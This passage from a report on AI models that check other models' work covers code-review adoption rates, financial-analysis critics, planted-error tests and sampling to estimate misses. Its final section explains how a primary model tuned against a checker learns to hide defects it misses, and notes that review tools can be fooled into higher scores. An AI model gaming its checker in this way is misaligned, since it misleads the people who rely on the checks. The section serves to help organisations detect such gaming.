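Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, used a stricter test. They studied 278,790 review discussions from 300 open-source projects and picked out the comments that proposed replacement code. A suggestion counted as adopted only if all of these were true:

- The author changed the line in question.
- The new line was closer to the suggestion than to the original.
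- Nobody reversed the change.
- The project merged the pull request.

By this standard, projects adopted 16.6% of AI suggestions and 56.5% of human ones. For suggestions about defects alone, the rates were 16.7% and 53.7%. Nearly all the AI suggestions concerned human-written code, so these rates may not indicate how well AI reviewers do on AI-written work.

Projects adopted a smaller percentage of the AI reviewers' suggestions than of people's, but about the same number. They adopted about 14,600 of the 88,011 changes AI reviewers proposed and about 14,500 of the 25,673 that people proposed. Code authors therefore had to deal with more than three times as many suggestions from AI to get a similar number of adopted changes. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how quickly they could dismiss the bad ones, which Zhong and colleagues did not measure.

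Between 85% and 87% of the discussions that an AI reviewer started ended with its first comment, so many code authors apparently dismissed the comments by not replying. When projects adopted AI suggestions, the code grew longer and more complex than it did after human suggestions. The extra code might come from clumsy repairs, but necessary safety checks also add code.

### Why the figures disagree

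Each of these figures measures something different, and none of them is the share of flags that were correct.

| What was counted | Source | Result | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer marked the finding as incorrect | Anthropic | Under 1% | People can ignore a wrong finding without marking it |
| The author changed the code | Trębacz and colleagues | 46–53% | A wrong comment can lead to a change, and a correct one can lead to nothing |
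| Someone marked the discussion as resolved | Cynthia and colleagues | 55–73% | People can close a discussion without changing anything |
| The merged code resembled the suggestion | Zhong and colleagues | 17% | An author may fix the problem in another way |
| The project merged the pull request | Chowdhury and colleagues | 45% | The result depends on the whole change and on whether anyone wanted it |

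One supervising model could produce most of these results at once. In the running example, it raises 102 flags, and 56 are correct. Suppose the analysts edit the report after 50 of the correct flags and four of the wrong ones. They mark 75 flags as resolved and one as incorrect, and ignore the rest. The hospital could then truthfully report that 53% of flags led to a change, and that analysts marked 74% as resolved and fewer than 1% as incorrect, even though the model's precision was 55%.

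Anthropic's figure of under 1% is the easiest to misread as a measure of precision. In the projects that Cynthia and colleagues studied, only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments received a reply. In the sample of replies, about one in seven said the comment was wrong. If that share holds for all the replies, developers explicitly called about 150 of the 54,713 total comments wrong, or 0.3%. By that measure, the AI reviewers in those projects would look as accurate as Anthropic's, even though developers left more than a quarter of their comments unresolved. Anthropic's engineers may mark errors more diligently, but the company doesn't say how many findings they marked at all.

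Even a count of changes is hard to interpret without knowing who made them. In *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026) studied Kleene, an AI code reviewer they built for the Japanese company GA technologies. Developers run it on their own code before opening a pull request. In its automatic mode, Kleene repairs the code itself and records its comment as "fixed", although no person has judged the comment.

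One repair can also be counted more than once. Asada and colleagues found 190 comments that cited one of the company's review rules and had a recorded code change. Of these, 58 referred to the same line as another comment from the same session that also had a recorded change. Some comments can't lead to a change because they don't ask for one. This was true of 45 comments in a separate sample of 79 that cited a rule. The researchers warn against comparing their rates with those of tools that review pull requests.

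The tools and their users differ as well. OpenAI adjusted its reviewer to favour precision, while Anthropic chose depth over speed. Engineers at these companies can report problems to the colleagues who build the tools, and may be more willing to trust the results. An open-source contributor may encounter a reviewer that someone else switched on. The similar results for Codex, with changes after 53% of comments in OpenAI's data and 55% of comments resolved in open-source projects, are therefore probably a coincidence.

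*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* takes a more direct approach, testing whether a program is more correct after the review than before. This works for programming problems with known tests, but few pull requests or business reports come with a complete set of tests.

None of the five measures counts misses. If the supervising model in the running example had missed 100 defective reports instead of 24, its recall would have been 36% instead of 70%, and every other figure would have stayed the same. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) gives one indication of how much a reviewer can leave out. It compared 447 improvements that people had suggested on 179 pull requests with ChatGPT's suggestions for the same changes. ChatGPT suggested only 10% of the improvements that people had. It also raised many other points, and about 40% of those were meaningful.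 Many of the human suggestions concerned quality rather than defects, so the result doesn't mean that ChatGPT missed 90% of the bugs. But an organisation that replaced its human reviewers with ChatGPT would have lost most of these suggestions.

### Financial analysis

Outside software, few results have been measured in real use. Microsoft's reported gains for Critique, for instance, were measured on benchmark tasks. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account, covering 522 sessions of financial analysis for customers of Isotopes AI. All its authors work for the company.

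The system uses separate models to do the work and to criticise it. A planning model first writes a plan and the standards that the result must meet, and the customer approves them. Other models then write code to analyse the data, and the system runs it. Three kinds of critic check the code, the charts, and whether the final output meets the customer's request. Each can reject the work and force another attempt. The critics use models from different developers than the models that write the code.

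| What happened | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The work passed at the first attempt | 130 | 24.9% |
| It passed after the code critic rejected a draft | 337 | 64.6% |
| It passed after the chart critic rejected a draft | 7 | 1.3% |
| It passed after the output critic rejected a draft | 7 | 1.3% |
| The critics approved it, but the customer rejected it | 41 | 7.9% |

In one session, the system had to match nine invoices from three suppliers with a company's recorded expenses. The code critic detected that the first drafts of the program failed to extract some invoice numbers, dates and totals. The program would still have run without them and produced a plausible result. After several more attempts, the system matched eight invoices and correctly reported that payment for the ninth was still pending.

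The code critic caught nearly all the errors that either critic found, including syntax errors and incorrect use of other software. Some of these would have appeared as soon as the program ran, and Vijayaraghavan and colleagues don't report how many sessions would have succeeded if the writing model had seen the error messages and tried again. The output critic, which had the harder task of judging whether the finished analysis was what the customer wanted, caught only seven of the 48 remaining failures.

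The paper's 92.1% success rate is the share of sessions that customers didn't reject. A session would count as a success even if the customer failed to notice a wrong total. Some customers also rejected work because they disliked the colours of a chart, so not every rejection meant the work contained an error.

The paper also counts every draft that a critic rejected as defective, although the company couldn't measure false alarms. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues argue that false alarms correct themselves, because the critic will probably approve a later attempt. But another attempt can make good work worse. In a small test, they asked a single model to verify its answer in five cases where it had correctly found a $40 discrepancy in the accounts. In three, it changed its answer to a wrong one.

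The whole system was right in 18 of 20 runs on the same accounts. A single model was right in six of ten runs and expressed high confidence in all ten. This is encouraging, but it is only one task, and the difference isn't statistically significant with so few runs.

Retries accounted for 38.6% of the credits that customers paid for and 21.8% of the processing time in the 392 sessions that didn't pass at the first attempt. The 109 sessions with six or more extra rounds used 68% of the credits spent on retries. Limiting the number of attempts would save much of that money, though some of those sessions did eventually succeed.

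Vijayaraghavan and colleagues call the remaining 7.9% a practical floor for automated checking. They attribute these failures to ambiguous requests, matters of taste and unusual cases that require specialist knowledge. This may be too pessimistic, because they did not test whether more information would help. For example, a critic given the end date of the customer's financial year could catch an error that depended on it. The system could also ask about an ambiguous request before starting, as it already did in 30 sessions where it found information missing.

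### Clinical notes and legal drafts

No sound primary source appears to report measured results from a supervising model in everyday use on clinical notes or legal drafts. The radiology study described earlier compared ways to find errors in reports, which helps in choosing a design but doesn't show what happens when doctors receive error flags every day.

The financial results are weak evidence of how well a critic would work in a hospital or law firm. A critic can easily tell that an invoice number is missing, because every invoice should have one. But it needs the patient's record to notice that a discharge letter omits an allergy, and it needs to know the client's wishes to notice that a contract gives away a right the client wanted to keep. These failures are closer to the ones the output critic mostly missed. Hospitals and law firms considering a supervising model would therefore have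 to measure its performance on their own documents.

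## Testing the supervising model and keeping it up to date

User feedback reveals false alarms but not misses. In the running example, the analysts will come across the 46 false alarms as they work, but an analyst who sees no flag on a defective report has no reason to complain until the defect causes trouble.

Relying on this feedback can lead an organisation to miss more defects. Suppose the analysts complain about false alarms, and the IT department switches from the middle threshold to the strict one. False alarms fall from 46 to 8 and the complaints stop, but misses double from 24 to 48. The hospital won't notice the misses unless it looks for them. It can plant defects and count how many the model finds, have experts read a random sample of the reports the model passed, or trace defects that come to light later.

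### Planting defects on purpose

Seeded defects, which OpenAI used to train CriticGPT, also make a good test, because the organisation knows where each one is. The hospital could proceed like this:

1. Take 50 finished reports that experts have already checked.
2. Copy each report and insert one defect of a type that has occurred in real drafts. Record its location, type and severity.
3. Run the supervising model on the altered copies and the originals, with the instructions and files it has in normal use.
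4. Count the defects it finds, by type and severity, and the false alarms on the originals.
5. Delete the altered copies, so that none of them reaches the purchasing committee.

If the model finds 35 of the 50 defects, its recall on the test is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 81%. This interval is narrow enough to rule out a very poor model, but not to choose between two similar ones.

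A test with planted errors measures recall only for the kinds of errors someone thought to plant. People inventing errors often just change a number, whereas a real draft may depend on a wrong assumption that runs through the whole document. Planted errors also rarely match the mistakes the primary model tends to make. A checker from the same model family may miss those mistakes, so it may do better in the test than in use.

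### Planted errors in research papers

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They kept one clean copy of each paper and made three altered ones. Each altered copy had one error in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one in the general text, and each error was subtle, clear or blatant. For example, a subtle citation error slightly misquotes a value from the cited paper, while a blatant one reverses that paper's conclusion. A panel of three models then checked which of the 357 errors each AI reviewer had found.

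The table covers some of the twelve reviewers and gives the share of errors each found in the astrophysics papers. The short prompt is one sentence that asks for a referee's report, and the long one has 978 lines of instructions. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which can run programs and download papers. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, must open the cited papers and uses software to check mathematics and numbers.

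| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, short prompt | 9% | 42% | 19% | 44% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 21% | 79% | 55% | 58% | 53% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |

Most reviewers found more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. Skepthical, along with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code when given the long prompt, still caught 57–73% of the subtle errors. Two small models trained specifically on reviewing tasks caught fewer than 5% of even the blatant errors, so a buyer shouldn't assume that a specialised reviewer is a good one.

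An overall score depends on the mix of errors in the test. Claude Code with the long prompt found 91% of the wrong numbers but only 27% of the wrong citations. If half of an organisation's real defects were citation errors and the rest were spread evenly over the other three types, the same detection rates would give a recall of about 50% instead of 61%. An organisation that records its defects by type can make this correction itself.

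With the same model and tools, replacing Claude Code's short prompt with a long one raised its overall score from 29% to 61% in astrophysics and from 34% to 73% in machine learning. In the astrophysics test, Claude Code wrote and ran 21 programs to check the papers when it had the long prompt, and none when it had the short one.

Tools helped less consistently. In astrophysics, Claude Code with the long prompt found significantly more numerical and mathematical errors than a single call to the same Claude model. In machine learning, neither difference was significant, and Claude Code found slightly fewer mathematical errors. Neither version of Claude Code opened a cited paper in the astrophysics runs. Skepthical, which was required to open cited papers, found far more citation errors in that field. It had no such lead in machine learning, perhaps because the models' training had already covered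 that literature well. An organisation that wants a supervising model to consult sources should require it to do so and check the logs to confirm that it did.

On the clean copies of the astrophysics papers, fewer than 9% of each system's flags were clearly false, apart from those of the two small reviewers. For single models with the long prompt, the share was higher on the machine learning papers, at 11.5–22.7%. These percentages are shares of flags, so they aren't comparable with the 5% in the running example, which is the share of sound reports that the model wrongly flags. Flags about mathematics were by far the least reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

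The share of flags that are false can also rise even when readers have fewer false flags to check, so a test report should give both the share and the count. In machine learning, the long prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false flags from 12 to 9, but the share of its flags that were false rose from 9% to 13% because it raised only about half as many flags in total.

The ranking of the reviewers is less certain than these general patterns. Zubeldia and colleagues had a person check the panel's detection verdicts for only one paper. They also used Skepthical's own mathematics module to decide which mathematical flags on the clean copies were false, which may have biased the results in Skepthical's favor. Skepthical also uses models from three developers, so some of its lead may come from the extra models.

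### Planted errors in clinical trials

The October 2026 preprint *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials* reports much higher scores on medical papers. According to the Polish technology site Geekweek, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California tested 15 models on three manuscripts from a 2008 study of human reviewers. The human reviewers had found 27% of the planted errors, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% and the weakest model found more than half.

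The preprint's 27% figure for human reviewers comes from *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a trial of whether training helps reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about the failings of peer review, says that each manuscript contained nine major and five minor errors, and that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each one. On average, they found 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, or 29–33%. The 27% may also count the minor errors.

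The comparison is unfair to the human reviewers in several ways. Nobody had asked them to list every error, so many may have stopped once they found a flaw serious enough to reject the paper. A model continues checking after it finds such a flaw, as the computer scientist Nihar Shah pointed out to *Science*. The models could also apply today's standards for clinical trials, some of which weren't in general use in 2008. And the comparison sets the best of 15 models, at 96%, against the average of hundreds of people, at 27%. A fair test would give current reviewers the same manuscripts and instruct them to find every error.

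The 2008 manuscripts could also have been in the models' training data. To reduce this risk, Rust's team planted the same types of error in 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended, and gave the models no internet access. The best score was 99%. Gomenyuk (2026), on the Russian science site N + 1, reports that two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored the reviews against a fixed answer key with the authorship hidden. The top scorer is another Anthropic model, so the scoring may have been biased towards it, although an answer key leaves less room for bias than ranking whole answers.

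The models also reported faults in 14–29% of cases with no planted fault. Some of these faults may have been real, because the most common was that a paper's conclusions went beyond its results. But if the rate applies to whole documents, even 14% would mean 129 false alarms on the 920 sound reports in the running example, compared with 46 at the middle threshold.

People wrote the papers in both studies, though some of the more recent papers may have been written with AI help. The results are good evidence that current models can find planted errors, but they don't measure how well a model checks AI-written work, which may contain mistakes the checking model would also make. The hospital should therefore plant its defects in reports written by its own primary model.

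### Reading a random sample of what the model passed

Expert review of unflagged reports can reveal kinds of defects that nobody thought to plant. In the running example, 898 reports have no flag, and 24 of them are defective. A random sample of 200 unflagged reports should contain about five defective ones (200 × 24 ÷ 898 = 5.3).

If the experts find five defective reports, the best estimate is that 2.5% of the unflagged reports, or about 22, are defective. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.8% to 5.7%, or 7 to 52 reports. Since the model flagged 56 defective reports, this interval puts its recall between 52% and 89%.

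Suppose instead that the experts find none. The hospital can't conclude that the model missed nothing, but it can calculate an upper bound:

- If a share p of the unflagged reports is defective, the chance that 200 random ones are all sound is (1 − p)²⁰⁰.
- That chance is 5% when p is 1 minus the 200th root of 0.05, which is about 1.5%.
- 1.5% of 898 is some 13 reports.

The hospital could therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 13 of the unflagged reports are defective. When a sample contains no defects, dividing 3 by the sample size gives an approximate upper bound on the defect rate. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would require reading 3,000 reports without finding a defect. Random sampling is too slow for very rare and very serious defects, such as a wrong drug dose, and planted defects are more informative.

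Sampling also takes a lot of time. At half an hour per report, 200 reports take 100 hours, about twice as long as the hospital spends on all 102 flagged ones. The hospital could read 50 each quarter and combine the results after a year, as long as neither the models nor the work had changed.

The experts will miss some defects too. If they notice 80% of them, they will find about four of the five in the sample, and the hospital will underestimate the supervising model's misses by a fifth. The hospital could measure and correct for this by planting a few known defects in the sample. It should also include some flagged reports and hide the flags, since experts who know a report has already passed a check may read it less carefully.

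### What expert judgement adds

Experts can also judge criticisms that don't correspond to any planted error. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists assess 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. This took 469 hours, or almost ten minutes per criticism.

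Of the criticisms from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 60.0% were correct, important and well supported by evidence, compared with 48.2% from the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers were wrong more often than that human reviewer, so a test of correctness alone would have favoured the human. But when the AI reviewers were right, their points were more often important and well supported.

The AI reviewers had an advantage because their instructions allowed them at most five criticisms per paper. They made 4.2 on average, while the human reviews contained 8.8, and a reviewer who reports only the strongest points will usually have a larger share of good ones. The three AI reviewers used models that their developers have since replaced.

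About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were ones that no human reviewer had raised. A test that used the human reviews as its answer key would have given these no credit, however good they were. The scientists also explained their ratings, and Kim, Yoon and colleagues used the explanations to identify 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviewers. The AI reviewers often didn't know the conventions of a specialist field, lost track of details across a long paper and its supplements, or exaggerated minor problems. An organisation can act on findings like these, for instance by adding its field's conventions to the supervising model's instructions.

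To save money, the hospital might ask another AI model to read the sample of unflagged reports, but this is a poor substitute for an expert. Criticisms from two AI reviewers matched in 21% of comparisons, compared with only 3% for two human reviewers. A second model is therefore likely to overlook some of the same defects, which would make the estimate of misses too low. A single expert would probably miss some defects too, because a human reviewer typically raised only about a quarter of another's points. The most important reports in the sample are worth paying two people to read independently.

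### Tracing defects that surface later

Some misses come to light on their own. A refrigerator breaks down, the hospital rereads the report that recommended it, and someone notices the wrong failure rate. If the hospital kept a record of the check, it can find out what happened:

| What the record shows | What to change |
|---|---|
| The model had the evidence and raised no flag | Add the case to the tests, and try new instructions or another model |
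| The model could not open the source | Its access to files |
| The model found the defect, but the threshold suppressed the flag | The threshold for that type of defect |
| The model raised a flag, and someone dismissed it | How staff handle flags |
| Someone introduced the defect after the check | Where the check sits in the workflow |

Only the first three are misses by the checking system. Without the record, the hospital might replace the model even though the problem was a rushed analyst.

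Defects discovered later are real and have real consequences, which planted defects can only imitate. Datadog and Anthropic used such defects when they replayed past incidents. But the model's recall can't be calculated from them, because nobody knows how many defects are still undiscovered. If the hospital in the running example discovered only six of the 24 missed defects, it would calculate a recall of 90% (56 ÷ 62) instead of 70%.

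Errors in published research may be found only after others have relied on it. *Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials* (Jané and Mvududu, 2026) describes Audit Clinical Evidence, an initiative that checks published trials for errors and misconduct and tries to get the errors corrected. Its first two audits found 139 violations of research integrity, but 26 clinical guidelines and 94 systematic reviews had already cited the flawed trials. Finding an error doesn't always lead to a correction, either. An audit reported in The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 biomedical papers. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of those papers.

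An organisation should save the defects it traces and test each new version of the supervising model on them. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* takes this approach in science, using 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. If the collection is public, a model may have read about the retraction during training. This is less likely with a hospital's private reports.

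### When to test again

All these measurements describe one combination of models, instructions and documents. Zubeldia and colleagues' results suggest how quickly they can go out of date. With the same short prompt, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points. With the same model and the same long prompt, GPT-5.5 found 18% of the citation errors in astrophysics and 58% in machine learning. A hospital could use this routine:

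| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| The primary model changes | Plant defects in its new drafts, and read a new random sample of unflagged reports |
| The supervising model changes | Run the old and new versions on the same altered and original reports before switching |
| The instructions, tools or threshold change | Do the same with the old and new settings |
| A new kind of work arrives | Build a new set of planted defects, and have people read everything until the results are in |
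| Every month | Repeat a small fixed test |
| Every quarter | Read 50 unflagged reports, and review the defects traced since the last quarter |

The hospital needs the new sample after an upgrade to the primary model because defects may become rarer and differ in kind, which would lower the supervising model's precision even if that model stays the same. The monthly test covers unannounced changes, such as a supplier updating a model without changing its name, or a change in file permissions that cuts off access to half the sources.

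When the hospital compares two versions, it should look at individual defects as well as totals. Suppose the old version finds 70 of 100 planted defects and the new one finds 76. The new version might have found 14 defects that the old one missed, but missed eight that the old one found. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 29% of the time, so the improvement may not be real. And if most of the eight defects it missed were incorrect failure rates, while the 14 it newly found were clumsy sentences, the hospital should keep the old version.

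It should run this comparison while both versions are still available. Developers eventually withdraw commercial models, and after that nobody can rerun the old version on new test material.

### When the primary model learns to satisfy the checker

A supervising model's flags become a less reliable measure of quality when people adjust the primary model to reduce them. Suppose the hospital's IT department changes the primary model's instructions each week and keeps whichever version draws the fewest flags. Some changes will improve the reports, but others will only make defects harder for this checker to detect. For example, if the checker compares figures with cited documents, a draft with fewer figures and vaguer claims will get fewer flags, although it is less useful to the analyst. Both kinds of change reduce the number of flags, so the department can't use that number to distinguish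 them and will keep both.

Automatic retries can select for defects the checker misses, because they discard drafts in which it finds a defect and keep the first one in which it doesn't. Training a model on the checker's approval has a much stronger effect because it repeats this selection many thousands of times. It reinforces whatever the checker approves, including outputs with defects it misses, even if the model has no intention to deceive. People can also exploit a checker's weaknesses. Science News' *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* reports that AI review tools can be tricked into giving research higher scores, and Zubeldia and colleagues list deliberate exploitation of known weaknesses among the risks of using such tools widely.

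In the running example, suppose that after months of adjustment the supervising model flags only 20 defective reports in 1,000 instead of 56, while its false alarms stay at 46. The dashboard shows a fall of almost two-thirds in confirmed defects, but the flags would look the same whether the primary model had improved or had only learned to satisfy the checker. In the first case, there may be only about 29 defective reports left. In the second, there may still be 80, of which 60 now pass without a flag.

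The hospital can tell these cases apart by having people review a random sample of the unflagged reports, which now number 934. If nine of them are defective, a sample of 200 should contain about two, but if 60 are, it should contain about 13. The hospital could also run the old and new versions of the primary model on the same requests and ask experts which reports they would rather rely on, without telling them which version wrote each one.

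This works only if the human review is *held out*, meaning that nobody uses its results to adjust the primary model. If the IT department sees the experts' verdicts each week and keeps the version the experts rate highest, the primary model will start to adapt to those experts' blind spots too. To fix the defects the experts find, the hospital can give the IT department the verdicts on half of the sample and reserve the other half for deciding whether the system is good enough to keep.
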